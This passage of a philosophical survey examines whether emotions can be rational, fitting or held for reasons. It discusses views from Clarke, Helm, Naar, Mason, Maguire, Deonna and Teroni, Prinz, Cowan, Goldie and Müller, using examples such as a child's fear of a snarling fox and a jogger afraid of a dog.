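Clarke (1986), in *Emotions: Rationality Without Cognitivism*, also defends the view that emotions can be rational without depending on propositional attitudes. He says that cognitivists ascribe to emotions the features of such attitudes, including syntax, meaning and justifiability.

De Sousa's 1979 paper, which Clarke cites, suggests how emotions might have standards of their own. Suppose a small child learns to fear a snarling dog and is later afraid of a snarling fox. She need not believe anything about foxes or have the concept of danger. Her fear is still right for the situation, and it would be wrong if the fox were only yawning. Her father could correct that mistake by letting her watch a fox yawn until she could tell a yawn from a snarl, without first getting her to form a belief on which the fear depends.

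Clarke cites psychological evidence that feelings don't need prior thoughts. Robert Zajonc argued in a 1980 paper that people's feelings about a thing can come before, and be fairly independent of, the perceptual and cognitive processes that most theorists thought produced them. He and William Kunst-Wilson flashed shapes so briefly that people could not later tell them from new ones, but people still tended to prefer the shapes they had seen. Clarke also cites Jacob Steiner's finding that newborns make different faces in response to different tastes.

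Cognitivists also had evidence, from a 1962 experiment that Clarke cites too. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline and put them with an actor who behaved euphorically or angrily. Volunteers who did not know what the injection would do tended to share the actor's mood, which suggested that people need to interpret their arousal before it becomes a particular emotion. Steiner's babies count against a general version of this claim, because they can hardly be interpreting anything.

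This evidence supports Clarke's claim that emotions can occur without beliefs better than it supports the claim that such emotions can be rational. The people in Zajonc's experiment had no reasons for preferring one shape to another, and a baby's grimace at something bitter is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. If all emotions were like that, they would be arational. Clarke needs cases like the child and the fox, where a feeling that doesn't depend on any belief can still be right or wrong for its situation and can improve with experience. Such cases would also refute the reduction thesis, since the emotions would be rational without having other attitudes to derive their rationality from.

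Clarke finds it plausible that the mind has a "feeling module", like the specialised perceptual systems Jerry Fodor described, but he does not claim that what a person knows cannot affect it. This matters for his purposes because if nothing people learned could change their feelings, there would be little point in telling them that their feelings were unjustified.

### Emotions that call for other emotions

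Suppose Ruth's doctor rings to say her test was clear. She understands the news but feels nothing, and weeks later she still isn't relieved. We would naturally wonder why she had been so terrified. Similarly, if the result had been bad and the treatment had failed, we would expect her to be disappointed.

In *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm explains such expectations by saying that one emotion commits a person to others. He imagines being angry with his children for tracking mud into the house. They are the target of his anger, and its formal object is offensiveness. Its focus is having a clean house, which he cares about and which explains how they have offended him. His anger would be unwarranted if he didn't care about a clean house, or if somebody else had brought in the mud. But if he is angry, he ought also to worry about whether he can clean up before his dinner guests arrive, and to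 be relieved if he can or embarrassed if he can't. It would be inconsistent for him to be upset when the children pick up their toys without being asked.

He need not feel every one of these emotions, because people get distracted. But if he rarely noticed dirt, it would make no sense to say that a clean house mattered to him. Helm concludes that mattering to a person just is being the focus of a reliable and rational pattern of that person's emotions and desires. He calls this the "rationality of import" and says it doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between theoretical and practical reason. His standard is more demanding than Greenspan's, because she thinks a reasonable emotion is one a person may have, whereas Helm thinks someone who cares about a thing ought to have certain emotions about it.

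A consistent pattern of emotions doesn't show that its focus is worth caring about. The football supporter who despairs over a friendly match is consistent if he also dreads the next match and rejoices at every goal. Helm distinguishes what a person ought to feel, given what matters to him, from what ought to matter to him. He thinks judgments as well as emotions help answer the second question.

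Feelings and judgments can correct each other. A girl who is frightened of presenting her science project to the whole school may come to judge that it is an exciting opportunity, and then she ought to feel less afraid. But sometimes the judgment should be given up instead, as when Clara was right to be afraid of a younger Fido. When feelings and judgments conflict more deeply, people may have to change their patterns of feeling slowly. Helm calls the ability to do this "freedom of the heart", according to *Emotional Reason*, Metapsychology's review of his 2001 book.

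### Whether the pattern rests on a desire

A reductionist has a simpler explanation of why these emotions belong together. Ruth wants to be well. She is afraid when she believes something threatens her health, relieved when she believes the threat has passed, and disappointed when she believes her treatment has failed. A single desire and her changing beliefs account for all three emotions, so we don't seem to need commitments from one emotion to another. *Emotional Self Dissonance* (2026) describes a widely shared view that may seem to support this explanation. On that view, emotions reflect what people already care about, as an author's relief at finishing a manuscript reflects her investment in the project and in her career.

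One of Helm's arguments against Jesse Prinz does not count against this explanation. Prinz says that if you like something, interacting with it should cause joy or other positive feelings. Helm objects that joy would hardly be appropriate if he interacted with his prized Ming vase by shattering it on the floor. This is a good reason not to treat liking something as a mere tendency to have pleasant feelings about it. But a desire for the vase to stay in one piece would explain equally well why its owner should be upset.

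Helm's better argument is about what a desire is. A chess computer has goals and takes steps to achieve them, but it doesn't care about winning. Helm infers that a desire is more than a state that directs behaviour towards a goal, since someone who wants a thing normally finds it worth pursuing. He thinks it would be hard to make sense of her finding it worth pursuing if she were never afraid when it was under threat, relieved when the threat passed, or disappointed when she failed to get it. If he is right, Ruth's desire to be well can't come before the pattern, because having the desire partly consists in being disposed to have the emotions. The emotions don't come first either, since they are warranted only if her health really matters to her. Helm accepts that this account is circular but denies that the circle is vicious. He thinks emotions, desires and what matters to a person can be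 understood only together.

But some people seem to want things without having the emotions. Imagine a patient who keeps her appointments, takes bitter medicine and follows a dull diet, but never feels fear, relief or disappointment about her health. It seems natural to say that she wants very much to be well and that her illness has dulled her feelings. Helm could reply that she judges her health important, and that such judgments are also part of the pattern. But the more of the pattern she can sustain by judging and acting, the less reason there is to think emotions are essential to it.

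If Helm is right about desire, the reductionist has a problem even without counterexamples like Ruth. She wants to explain an emotion's rationality by attitudes that we can assess without first assessing the emotion. She can't do this if wanting to be well already includes being disposed to fear illness and to feel relieved at recovery. The unemotional patient is some evidence that people can have such desires without the emotions, so the reductionist may still be able to treat the desire as basic. But she then has to explain why someone who wanted to be well, and now believes that she is, ought to feel relieved, not just why people usually do.

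## Whether emotions are held for reasons, and whether fittingness is accuracy

De Sousa compares fear of something dangerous to a true belief, since both succeed. Many philosophers of emotion go further and say that an emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately. On this view, Clara's fear of toothless Fido is unfitting because it presents him as dangerous when he isn't. Naar attributes the view to Tappolet, and a very similar one to Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, who deny that fear explicitly represents danger but still compare its correctness to truth. Opponents of the accuracy view say that fittingness is a normative relation. They think that a dangerous thing merits fear, and that this involves more than the fear representing the thing accurately.

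The view that fittingness is accuracy would suit a judgmentalist, who could say that an accurate fear is just a true judgment that something is dangerous. She would still need to argue that fear is a judgment, because visual experiences can be accurate without being judgments. But if fittingness isn't accuracy, she can't explain it by the truth of a judgment. That would be less of a problem for a reductionist who models emotions on desires, because a desire can be inappropriate without being false.

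### Naar's four arguments

One of Naar's arguments starts from the ordinary remark that a woman is worthy of admiration. This means at least partly that something about her, such as her achievements, counts in favour of admiring her. Truth doesn't count in favour of belief in this way. If a coin has landed heads but I have no evidence of how it landed, I have no reason to believe that it landed heads. Many philosophers also accept that whatever makes a response fitting is a reason for that response. Müller points out that "because it's true" is a proper answer when someone asks about a belief, which may seem to show that truth does count in favour of belief. Naar replies that the accuracy view is supposed to describe a relation that perceptions also have to the world, and nobody has reasons for seeing a red circle. This is a good reply to a perceptual theorist, but not to someone who compares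 emotions only with beliefs.

Naar also argues that an unfitting emotion involves an additional mistake. A man might greatly overrate a saucer of mud and still not want it, so if he does want it, he seems to be making a further mistake. Similarly, being afraid of a harmless dog is different from taking it to be dangerous. A perceptual theorist will answer that someone may take the dog to be dangerous by fearing it, in which case he makes only one mistake. Even if he first judges that the dog is dangerous and then becomes afraid, it is not clear that his fear adds anything to criticise, since it would be odder, given what he thinks, if he felt nothing.

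Another argument concerns misleading evidence. If all the evidence suggests that a fraud is a hero, we may say that admiring him is appropriate from the admirer's point of view, though not objectively. We draw the same distinction about actions, such as calling the police because of excellent but misleading evidence of a burglary. But nobody says that a belief is objectively false but subjectively true. Naar infers that appropriateness is more like the justification of an action than like truth. However, the ordinary word "appropriate" covers warrant as well as fittingness, and we can draw a similar distinction about beliefs, since a false belief can be well supported. So the argument shows that "appropriate" can mean more than "accurate", but it doesn't show that "fitting" can.

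Naar's remaining argument is the most persuasive. An insulting remark can make both anger and walking out appropriate, seemingly in the same way. Walking out need not represent anything, so its appropriateness can't be accuracy. (Undeserved applause raised a similar problem for Hume.) One could reply that walking out is appropriate only as an expression of anger, just as an assertion is correct because it expresses a true belief. But people can slap someone or leave a room without being angry, and these acts do more than communicate. A defender of the accuracy view might insist that "appropriate" means one thing for emotions and another for actions, but would then have to explain why a single insult so often makes both appropriate.

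### Whether the urge to act must fit as well

In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason argues that accuracy is only part of fittingness. In one example, Beatrice has done something very wrong. Her guilt accurately presents how bad it was, but it is too weak because she feels hardly any urge to make amends. In another, Sophie makes a minor social blunder, can't stop thinking about it, and says she can never show her face there again. A friend who tells her it wasn't that embarrassing is criticising how much attention she gives the blunder and how strongly it moves her to hide.

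Emotional urges differ from many other motives in having what the psychologist Nico Frijda called "control precedence". They prepare the body for action, direct attention to their goal and interrupt whatever the person was doing. This helps to explain what is wrong with Ruth's terror at a small risk. Her terror may present the danger as no greater than it is. If so, the accuracy view implies that the terror is fitting, however much it dominates her attention.

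D'Arms has suggested a defence of the accuracy view. He and Jacobson hold that an emotion evaluates its object as a whole, through its feelings, attention and urges together. That grip would then be part of how Ruth's terror presents the size of the danger, so the terror would be inaccurate after all. Mason objects that the force of an emotion can fade while its evaluation stays the same. Someone who remembers a minor offence ten years later may resent it much less strongly but still see it as equally serious. D'Arms could answer that only her judgment has stayed the same, and that her resentment now presents the offence as smaller. But the offence need not seem smaller to her, and Mason takes this as evidence that her resentment doesn't present it that way.

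An emotion can also be unfitting even though it involves the right urge. Peter has betrayed Sonia and feels a suitably strong urge to make amends, but his guilt presents the betrayal as less serious than it was. Mason concludes that a fitting emotion must both represent its object accurately and involve an urge that the balance of reasons supports. The second requirement doesn't apply to emotions that properly involve no urge, such as a reader's indignation at Severus Snape, whom nobody can hold to account because he doesn't exist.

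This account doesn't reduce an emotion's fittingness to the combination of a true belief and a reasonable desire, though a belief-desire theorist might read it that way. Ruth's urge is excessive even though her beliefs and desires match Sam's. Mason also allows only certain reasons to count in favour of the urge. For guilt, these must be facts that help to make the action a culpable offence, and so something that merits guilt. We would therefore need a standard for guilt before we could say which desires are reasonable in the required sense.

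### Whose concerns count

Pål-Wallin holds that whether an emotion is fitting depends on the agent's own concerns. This would explain why mud on the floor may merit anger from Helm, who cares about a clean house, but not from a lodger who doesn't. The view is harder to accept in the case of a son who has never cared about his loving mother and feels nothing when she dies. If only his own concerns count, her death does not merit grief from him. Many people would say that it does, and that his not caring is part of what is wrong with him. Someone who agrees with Pål-Wallin could accept that the son ought to have cared but deny that his lack of grief is a separate fault.

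Even if concerns are desires, this view need not support reductionism. An emotion's fittingness could depend only partly on a person's desires, as Ruth's case suggests.

### Whether there are reasons for emotions

Barry Maguire argued in 2018 that there are no reasons for affective attitudes such as fear and admiration. On his view, it is a mistake to call the facts that make an emotion fitting reasons for it, though this seems natural if things can merit emotions. Naar points out that Maguire, who was not defending the accuracy view, can agree that fittingness is normative and deny only that it is a matter of reasons.

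In *We Have No Reason to Think There Are No Reasons*, Faraci describes Maguire's argument that reasons for action have weights and combine to settle what someone ought to do, whereas facts that make emotions fitting do neither. When Maguire's grandmother died, relief was fitting because she had been suffering greatly, and sadness was fitting because she had been the funny matriarch of the family. These facts did not compete. If relief and sadness had been equally fitting, they would not have cancelled out and left him with nothing to feel.

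Maguire also imagines a knight facing a dragon that has sharp claws, can swipe at him and looks as if it might want to. He thinks these facts together form one source of support for fear, not separate reasons that add up. And he thinks that when we say there is more reason to fear wolves than dogs, we mean only that it is fitting to fear wolves more.

Faraci replies that these contrasts come from differences between actions and emotions, not from different kinds of support. If one button will save five people and another will save a sixth, I have a reason to push each, and the reasons don't compete, because I can push both. Reasons compete only when there is some tension between the things they support. Maguire's reasons to be relieved that his grandmother's suffering was over and sad that she was gone didn't compete, because he could feel both. As for weight, most actions are all or nothing,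 but when they aren't, reasons for action also settle how much to do, such as whether to give a charity ten dollars or a thousand.

Faraci then has the dragon say that she just wants to be friends. Her claws or her murderous look alone might not outweigh this, but the two together might, and then fear would be fitting. Faraci admits that one could take all these facts as reasons for or against believing that the dragon is dangerous. But one could say the same about the knight's reasons for running away.

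Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, agrees with Maguire that if you win an award and then find that someone has vandalised your car, the damage gives you a reason to be angry but no reason against being joyful. Silva explains this by the formal objects of emotions. Only facts about offences bear on anger, so reasons for joy can't count against it, but evidence that there was no offence can. Silva still concludes that reasons for emotions exist and are a kind of their own. As with reasons for belief, the benefits of having the attitude are irrelevant. But someone with inconclusive evidence can suspend judgment, whereas reasons for emotions, like reasons for action, leave only two options, in this case feeling the emotion or not. Silva adds that Maguire's idea of a reason seems to rule out reasons for belief as well, which suggests that it is too narrow.

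### Anger at a friend who has an excuse

One of Silva's examples is a friend who stands you up because of a family emergency. Suppose Omar waits an hour in a restaurant for Leila, who had promised to come and hasn't called. He is angry, but then he learns that her father had collapsed and that she was with him in the ambulance.

A complete excuse does not show that the facts supporting anger differ from reasons, though Leila's case may look like a good one for Maguire. Omar now has nothing to be angry about, because Leila has not wronged him, so the emergency seems to remove the support for anger rather than outweigh it. But reasons for action can disappear in the same way. If Omar had released Leila from her promise that morning, it would have given her no reason to come to dinner, not even a weak one.

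Partial excuses support Faraci and Silva's view. Suppose Leila's bus broke down and her phone was dead. If only the bus had broken down, she could have rung Omar, and if only her phone had been dead, she could have come. Either excuse alone would leave Omar some grounds for anger, but together they leave none, so the excuses combine. If another passenger would have lent her a phone, a little anger may still be fitting. Maguire can say that the excuses make the offence less serious, so less anger fits it. But it is hard to see how this differs from saying that they weigh against the broken promise, just as facts about a charity's accounts weigh against giving it a large sum.

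Mason describes guilt in the same way. If someone breaks an important promise to do a small amount of good, the promise is a reason for guilt and the good is a reason against it. How far the promise outweighs the good determines how serious the offence is and how much guilt is proportionate.

The case fits less well with Silva's claim that there is no third option. Before Omar hears from Leila, he might decide not to be angry until he knows what happened, which looks a lot like suspending judgment. Silva could reply that Omar suspends judgment only about whether Leila has wronged him, and that he simply isn't angry. But a man who has forgiven Leila isn't angry either, and he seems to be responding to his reasons differently from a man who hasn't made up his mind.

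Maguire can still reply that the promise, the bus and the phone together settle whether Leila wronged Omar, and that only the wrong makes his anger fitting. These facts would then weigh against each other only in settling whether she wronged him. This wouldn't show that Omar's judgment does the weighing, or that his anger is only as reasonable as his judgment that she wronged him, because the facts could settle whether she did without his judging anything. To reach that conclusion, a reductionist must also claim that his anger can be justified only through a judgment.

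### Seeing a snarling dog

A jogger who is afraid of a snarling, lunging dog can explain her fear by mentioning its teeth and the way it is moving. In *The Emotions* (2012), Deonna and Teroni observe that we ask for reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. Saying that you can see a yellow station wagon in the street normally settles whether one is there, but if you say that a remark is offensive because you are angry about it, people will ask why you are angry.

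Deonna and Teroni deny that the jogger's fear is justified only if she first judges, with good reason, that the dog is dangerous. A man who is verbally abused for his origins may be angry at once, without first judging the remark offensive, and we don't call his anger unjustified for that reason. People also often judge a remark offensive because it made them angry, and their anger couldn't support this judgment if the anger already depended on it. Besides, the judgment itself needs justifying. Saying that the man intuits the offensiveness doesn't help either, because he hasn't justified his anger if all he can say is that he sensed an insult in a remark that everyone else finds innocent.

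Their own answer is that an emotion is justified by its cognitive base, in this case the sight of the dog. The jogger's fear is justified if it rests on her awareness of features that, in her situation, make up a danger. This particular danger consists only of the dog's teeth, its behaviour, its distance from her and so on, so she doesn't have to detect its dangerousness as well. The account also counts the fear of the swimmer beside the replica shark as justified, because she seems to be aware of features that would make up a danger.

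Clara's fear is not justified, because an old dog's stiff walk and toothless mouth do not make it dangerous. Deonna and Teroni think their theory has the advantage of treating phobias as unjustified, not merely as mistaken, as an optical illusion is.

When the cognitive base is a belief, the belief has to be justified too. In one of their examples, Sylvia is afraid of losing her fortune because she believes a Chinese corporation is about to buy BMW. Her fear may be justified if the belief is based on inside information.

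### Echeverri's gap

Echeverri, in *Emotional Justification*, calls this the "simple view" and argues that it is incomplete. A person may know that a liquid is H2O without having learned that H2O is water. She is then not entitled to conclude that the liquid is water, although it is. The jogger may be in a similar position. Some harmless dogs have big teeth, and others move erratically because they are happy. If she is aware only of the dog's teeth and erratic movement, she would be jumping to conclusions by being afraid, even if these features do make this dog dangerous. Echeverri takes an emotion to be justified when a person is epistemically permitted to have it, and he thinks that what the jogger sees is not enough to permit her fear.

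He also thinks the simple view could be true only of basic emotions, such as fear and disgust. A man who is proud of the Lamborghini outside his house needs grounds for believing that he owns it, that owning one is an achievement, and that achievements impress the people he cares about, and seeing the car does not give him all of these grounds.

Deonna and Teroni answer a similar worry. A person may have to learn that animals which look a certain way are likely to attack, they say, but once she has learned this, the mere sight of such an animal frightens her. She can now recognise certain features, and she need not judge that she is in danger each time she does.

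This explains how the jogger can be afraid without judging that the dog is dangerous, but Echeverri asks what entitles her to be afraid. Suppose a man has learned to fear every dog that has big teeth and rushes about, whether it is vicious or playful. One day he meets a vicious one. He is aware of features that, in this situation, do make up a danger, so Deonna and Teroni's account seems to imply that his fear is justified. But he would have been just as afraid of a playful dog, and he seems to be right this time only by luck.

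Echeverri thinks we can close the gap by taking account of a person's emotional dispositions, which he also calls sentiments. He argues that these dispositions allow basic emotions to be justified without any earlier evaluative judgment. He prefers this to the view that we infer evaluative properties from what we see, because he thinks that view could leave us with no knowledge of values.

### Fear before judgment

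In a handbook chapter, Deonna and Teroni draw a diagram in which a cognitive base produces and may justify an emotion, which produces and may justify a value judgment. *From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements* (2012) argues that a justified emotion is sufficient for a justified value judgment. If this is right, the jogger's fear can be justified before she has judged that the dog is dangerous. That would be a problem for anyone who explains the rationality of her fear by the rationality of that judgment, because she hasn't made it yet.

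A judgmentalist will answer that the fear is the judgment, and that the sight of the dog justifies it directly. She can then accept most of what Deonna and Teroni say about justification. But the fear then does not get its rationality from a separate evaluative judgment. And to cover a small child's fear of the dog, she has to use "judgment" in the stretched sense that Scarantino criticised.

The belief-desire theory requires only that the jogger believe the dog may bite and want not to be bitten, not that she judge it dangerous. Deonna and Teroni hold that desires help to explain why people have the emotions they do, but don't help to justify them. A belief-desire theorist can reply that the dog's teeth would be no reason for fear if the jogger didn't mind being bitten. But minding isn't enough to justify fear, since the man who fears playful dogs as much as vicious ones also minds being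 bitten. If he has good evidence that some playful dogs bite and a sensible desire to avoid being bitten, but his fear is still unjustified, the fault lies in how he gets from the evidence and the desire to the fear.

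## Whether feelings directed at the world escape the objection

The man who fears playful dogs as much as vicious ones goes wrong in how his feelings respond to what he sees. If emotions are feelings, they must be able to go wrong in this way, which toothaches can't. Many philosophers therefore still hold that emotions are feelings but reject the comparison with toothaches. In their view, fear of a dog is a feeling directed at the dog, or at the danger it poses.

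A feeling needs more than an object to be rational or irrational, since a cat's stare has an object but can't be unreasonable. The feeling must also meet the three conditions that Pitcher's examples illustrate: it can be correct or incorrect, a person can have it for good or bad reasons, and it can be irrational given her own judgments.

### Prinz and the bodily alarm

Jesse Prinz agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body. He denies that they are only about the body, and his argument relies on a theory of how one thing can represent another. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and the mercury represents the temperature because someone built the thermometer to work that way. Natural selection can give a bodily process a similar function. The argument for fear runs roughly as follows:

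1. Sudden loud noises, looming objects and loss of support set off a characteristic pattern of bodily changes, which people can feel.
2. These situations are all dangerous, and the pattern evolved because it helped creatures to cope with danger.
3. A state represents whatever it has the function of being set off by.
4. So feeling this pattern represents danger.

Prinz takes his list of what emotions represent from the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who connects anger, for instance, with a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own. A reviewer of Prinz's 2004 book *Gut Reactions* finds this borrowing convincing but thinks Prinz has no compelling evidence for the theory as a whole.

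Prinz's theory does explain how a feeling can be incorrect. On Tye's view, the swimmer beside the replica shark accurately represents her own pulse. On Prinz's view, she also represents danger, and since there isn't any, her fear is mistaken.

It is less clear that fear has the function of detecting danger. Deigh's antelope, which wouldn't run from a live grenade, probably detects only certain sights, sounds and smells. Prinz can reply that humans learn new triggers. He says memory holds a "calibration file" of things that can set off an emotion, and that people add to it throughout their lives. An investor's fear of falling prices could then represent danger too.

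Deonna and Teroni also object that being aware of a pounding heart is not the same as being aware of a dog's dangerousness, because the two are different things. People can, by contrast, see H2O without knowing any chemistry, because the water they see is H2O. If the jogger is directly aware only of her heart, she has to infer that there is danger, as she might infer a fire from smoke, and then work out which nearby thing is dangerous. People don't usually become aware of danger in this way.

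Even if Prinz can answer this, he has not explained how anyone could be afraid for a reason. Suppose Pitcher's man on the bridge is afraid of falling only because a black cat has crossed his path, but the bridge really is unsafe. His fear is accurate. Prinz can say that black cats don't belong in the man's calibration file, but this criticism is like saying that a smoke alarm is wrongly wired to the doorbell. The wiring is bad, but the alarm isn't unreasonable and doesn't ring for a bad reason. Nor does the comparison explain why fear should yield to judgment. If burnt toast sets off the alarm and it keeps ringing after the householder knows there is no fire, that doesn't make the householder irrational.

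### Why we ask people why they are afraid

Perceptual theorists such as Tappolet and Döring hold that a jogger who is afraid of a dog is aware of the danger through her fear, much as she is aware of the dog's colour through sight, and does not have to infer the danger from her pounding heart. Her fear can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. It can also vary with the degree of danger more finely than her judgments do, and a small child can be afraid without having the concept of danger.

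Deonna and Teroni observe, however, that people have reasons for their fears but not for what they see. If we ask someone why he sees a tree, he might say that his neighbour has cut down a hedge. This explains why the tree is visible but doesn't justify his seeing it.

This brings back the old objection, with sight in place of toothache:

1. People can have emotions for reasons, and others can ask them to justify their emotions.
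2. Nobody has a perceptual experience for reasons.
3. So emotions are not perceptual experiences.

Sight seemed a better model than a toothache for feelings directed at the world because it can be correct or incorrect, but it is no better as a model where reasons are concerned.

Deonna and Teroni's point about cognitive bases may explain why we ask for reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. If Mary is indignant at Jonas's unjust remark, her indignation is based on what she knows about the remark, and we can ask whether that knowledge justifies it. Seeing a tree has no such base. The difference is especially clear if somebody tells Mary about the remark ten years later. She can't perceive the remark then, so it is hard to believe that she perceives its injustice.

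One reply is that we do ask for reasons when someone perceives what kind of thing an object is. Jonathan Mitchell suggests this in his review of Jean Moritz Müller's 2019 book, *The World-Directedness of Emotional Feeling*. It makes sense to ask a walker why she sees something as a willow tree, and she can cite its drooping branches. Perhaps fear is a perception of this more sophisticated sort. Müller answers that "seeing as" is an act or process that leads to a perception but is distinct from it. Mitchell doesn't think this settles the matter, because a perceptual theorist could say that we perceive kinds directly.

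But the branches may be the walker's reason for believing that the tree is a willow, rather than for her visual experience. If a gardener tells her that the tree is plastic, she should stop believing that it is a willow. It may still look like one to her, and nobody would think that it ought to stop looking that way, whereas we do think that Clara ought to stop fearing Fido.

### Cowan on experiences that depend on reasons

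In *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, Cowan accepts that people have emotions for reasons, but argues that we can still learn about value from emotions somewhat as we learn about colour from perceptions. He offers two ways to answer the objection.

The more direct answer is that some perceptual experiences also depend on reasons. Willy, an inexperienced prospector, badly wants to find gold, and his wish makes a yellowish pebble look to him like a gold nugget. If he believes that it is gold, his belief seems unjustified, even though it matches his experience. Cowan borrows Matthew McGrath's explanation, which is that Willy has moved from the appearance of a yellowish pebble to the appearance of a gold nugget in a way that would be bad reasoning if the appearances were beliefs. McGrath calls such a move a "quasi-inference". A quasi-inference can only pass on justification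 from the appearance it starts from, and a bad one, like Willy's, passes on none.

Cowan adds that it wouldn't be odd to ask Willy why the pebble looks like gold to him. Willy might mention its colour, as the jogger might mention the dog's teeth.

The example shows that an experience can fail to justify a belief because of how the experience arose, but it doesn't show that the experience itself is unjustified. A stopped clock can't justify a belief about the time either, but we don't say that it has bad reasons for showing noon. We may want to call Willy's experience unreasonable because he let his wishes influence it, but we could instead say that he is unreasonable only if he trusts it. Cowan doubts that cases like this will convince anyone who holds the standard view of perception.

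Cowan's other answer is to concede that emotions are not really perceptions. They resemble perceptions in some ways, but unlike perceptions, they are open to demands for reasons. Suppose that a man at a Christmas party tells his colleagues intimate details about his partner and then feels guilty. His guilt depends on his belief that he told them, and if that belief is unjustified, his guilt can't justify him in thinking that he did wrong. But according to Cowan, the man doesn't need to have already concluded that he did wrong, and his guilt can be what first justifies that conclusion.

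This may seem to let guilt justify itself. The man could infer from his guilt that he did wrong, and then cite the wrong to justify his guilt. Cowan replies that the man's belief that he did wrong only preserves the justification it got from the guilt, so it can't add to the guilt's own justification. He compares this to the position of a judge, who has the authority to sentence other people but not herself. The man may still argue in a circle if pressed to defend his guilt, but that doesn't show that his guilt is unjustified. Most people couldn't give a non-circular defence of the principle that everything is identical to itself, but they are still justified in believing it.

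This answer meets the demand for reasons, but it no longer relies much on the comparison with perception. Cowan suggests that the man's guilt may result from something like a quasi-inference, which starts from his belief about what he said and draws on his commitments, such as the importance of trust. We criticise his guilt by asking whether this step was a good one, and understanding how we see colours doesn't help us answer that.

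### Whether emotions have a channel of their own

Whiting also objects to perceptual theories on the grounds that we always perceive things in some particular way, such as by seeing or hearing them, and he argues that there is no such way in which emotions could perceive value. It can't be one of the five senses, because many people who are blind and deaf feel fear, and someone with no sense of smell or taste can feel disgust. Besides, sight normally responds directly to the thing seen, whereas fear usually responds to a thought or to another experience, such as the sight of a snake. The only remaining candidate is feeling, and he thinks introspection shows that emotional feelings don't present anything.

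Deonna and Teroni reject the perceptual theory, but they acknowledge that the lack of a sense organ isn't decisive against it. The complaint is also weak against Prinz, because people do have senses that register what is happening in their muscles and internal organs. Nor does Prinz need to claim that danger shows up in the feeling. On his theory, the feeling represents danger because of its function, and people can't usually discover a thing's function by introspection.

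The appeal to introspection is more damaging to philosophers who say that danger appears to us in fear. They may answer that the edginess Whiting describes in his guts and limbs could be a bodily sensation that accompanies the feeling they have in mind. He replies that he can't find any other feeling. When he is nervous before a dental appointment, for example, he finds only a restless sensation.

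### Goldie's feeling towards

Goldie thought there was another kind of feeling. On his view, a frightened person has a "feeling towards" the thing she fears. Deonna and Teroni stress that he means the way the emotion presents the world to us as having value, not an extra layer on top of an ordinary feeling. An emotion will usually contain other things as well, including bodily feelings.

Someone might posit such a feeling because of cases like Grant's, in which a man believes that a dangerous snake is approaching but feels no fear. Suppose his stomach is also churning because of something he ate. He now has the thought and the sensation, but he still isn't afraid. If we add that the thought must cause the sensation, we return to the theory that Pitcher's headache example refutes. Goldie can say that the man lacks a feeling towards the snake, and that no combination of a separate thought and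 a separate sensation would supply it.

This gives Pitcher the relevant difference between emotions and toothaches that he asked for. If a feeling towards a snake presents it as dangerous, the feeling can be mistaken, and the person can defend it by pointing to the snake's markings. But Deonna and Teroni object that the phrase is "a mere placeholder" for whatever makes us aware of value, since it doesn't explain how a feeling could do this. Goldie might reply that some experiences are basic and can't be explained in other terms. That could be true, but we would still want to know why we can have reasons for a feeling towards a snake but not for seeing its colour.

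### Feeling ready to act

Deonna and Teroni try to fill the gap with what they call an attitudinal theory. They first distinguish an attitude from its content. If John believes that it will rain and Julianne doubts it, their attitudes have the same content, but only John is mistaken if it stays dry. Similarly, one dog may frighten Julianne and amuse John. Both are responding to the dog, rather than to its danger or funniness, but they take different attitudes to it. Her attitude is correct if the dog is dangerous, and his is correct if it is funny.

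*The Emotions* identifies these attitudes with felt bodily stances. A frightened person feels her body poised to reduce the dog's likely effect on her, perhaps by fleeing or attacking first. An angry person feels poised for hostility, and an ashamed person feels poised to hide from other people. None of these feelings is about the body. A driver with a lorry coming at him feels his whole body braced against it. Once he has avoided it, he may stand at the roadside and notice his heart and his stomach. This suggests an answer to Whiting, who may find only an edgy sensation because he has turned his attention from the thing he fears to his own guts.

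It is less obvious that a readiness to act can be incorrect. A boxer waiting for the bell feels his body poised for hostility towards his opponent, but it would be odd to call this readiness incorrect on the grounds that the opponent has never offended him. Deonna and Teroni could say that the boxer lacks the complete pattern of feeling that makes up anger. The natural answer to what is missing is that he doesn't feel that his opponent has wronged him. But then the evaluation explains why the stance counts as anger, when the stance was supposed to explain how anger evaluates. In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona (2021) defends the perceptual theory and in turn challenges attitudinalists who still regard emotions as experiences of value.

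Deonna and Teroni's theory has more to offer on reasons. We ask people to justify their attitudes, including beliefs they didn't choose to form, and the jogger can defend her fear by citing what she sees of the dog. But not every felt readiness is open to such criticism. Someone behind a thick window may flinch when a ball hits the glass. Her body is poised to avoid the ball, but we don't usually call a flinch unjustified. The theory needs to explain why fear is more like a belief than a flinch. Part of the explanation may be that fear lasts longer and tends to change when people learn more about its object.

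On Deonna and Teroni's account, Clara's fear of toothless Fido is unjustified, but this doesn't explain the conflict with her judgment. The conflict remains when Fido is young and stands in a threatening way, because what she sees then justifies her fear and she still judges him harmless. Deonna and Teroni can explain it by adopting Grzankowski's principle that Clara is bound to violate a standard whether or not Fido is dangerous. The principle suits their theory because it applies to attitudes that have standards of fittingness.

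### Müller on taking a position

Müller (2018), in *Emotion as Position-Taking*, thinks that comparing emotion with perception gets the direction of an emotion wrong. When someone feels joy while looking at a landscape, for example, she registers the houses and the mountain presented to her, but in her joy she takes a favourable stand towards them. Müller borrows a metaphor from the phenomenologist Dietrich von Hildebrand, in which the object speaks and we listen when we perceive, but we speak when we feel joy.

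To make this more than a metaphor, Müller explains taking a position in terms of pleasure and displeasure. An emotion feels good or bad because it is the felt satisfaction or frustration of something the person cares about. When someone is glad to have finished a day's work, she feels her desire to finish it being satisfied, and in feeling this she approves of what has happened. Surprise need not feel good or bad, so Müller has to exclude it. He argues that it isn't an emotion because a person can be surprised when nothing she cares about is at stake.

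This resembles Goldstein's hedonic theory, on which fear is an unpleasant feeling that comes from a thought of danger. But Müller says that the apparent danger is the person's reason for her fear, and not just its cause. In support, he points out that it sounds contradictory to say that Maria is afraid of an approaching motorbike, but not because it seems even remotely threatening to her. This test also distinguishes fear from Pitcher's headache, since it isn't odd to say that a man has a headache, but not because anything seems bad to him. His worries may have caused this headache, but headaches don't need such a cause.

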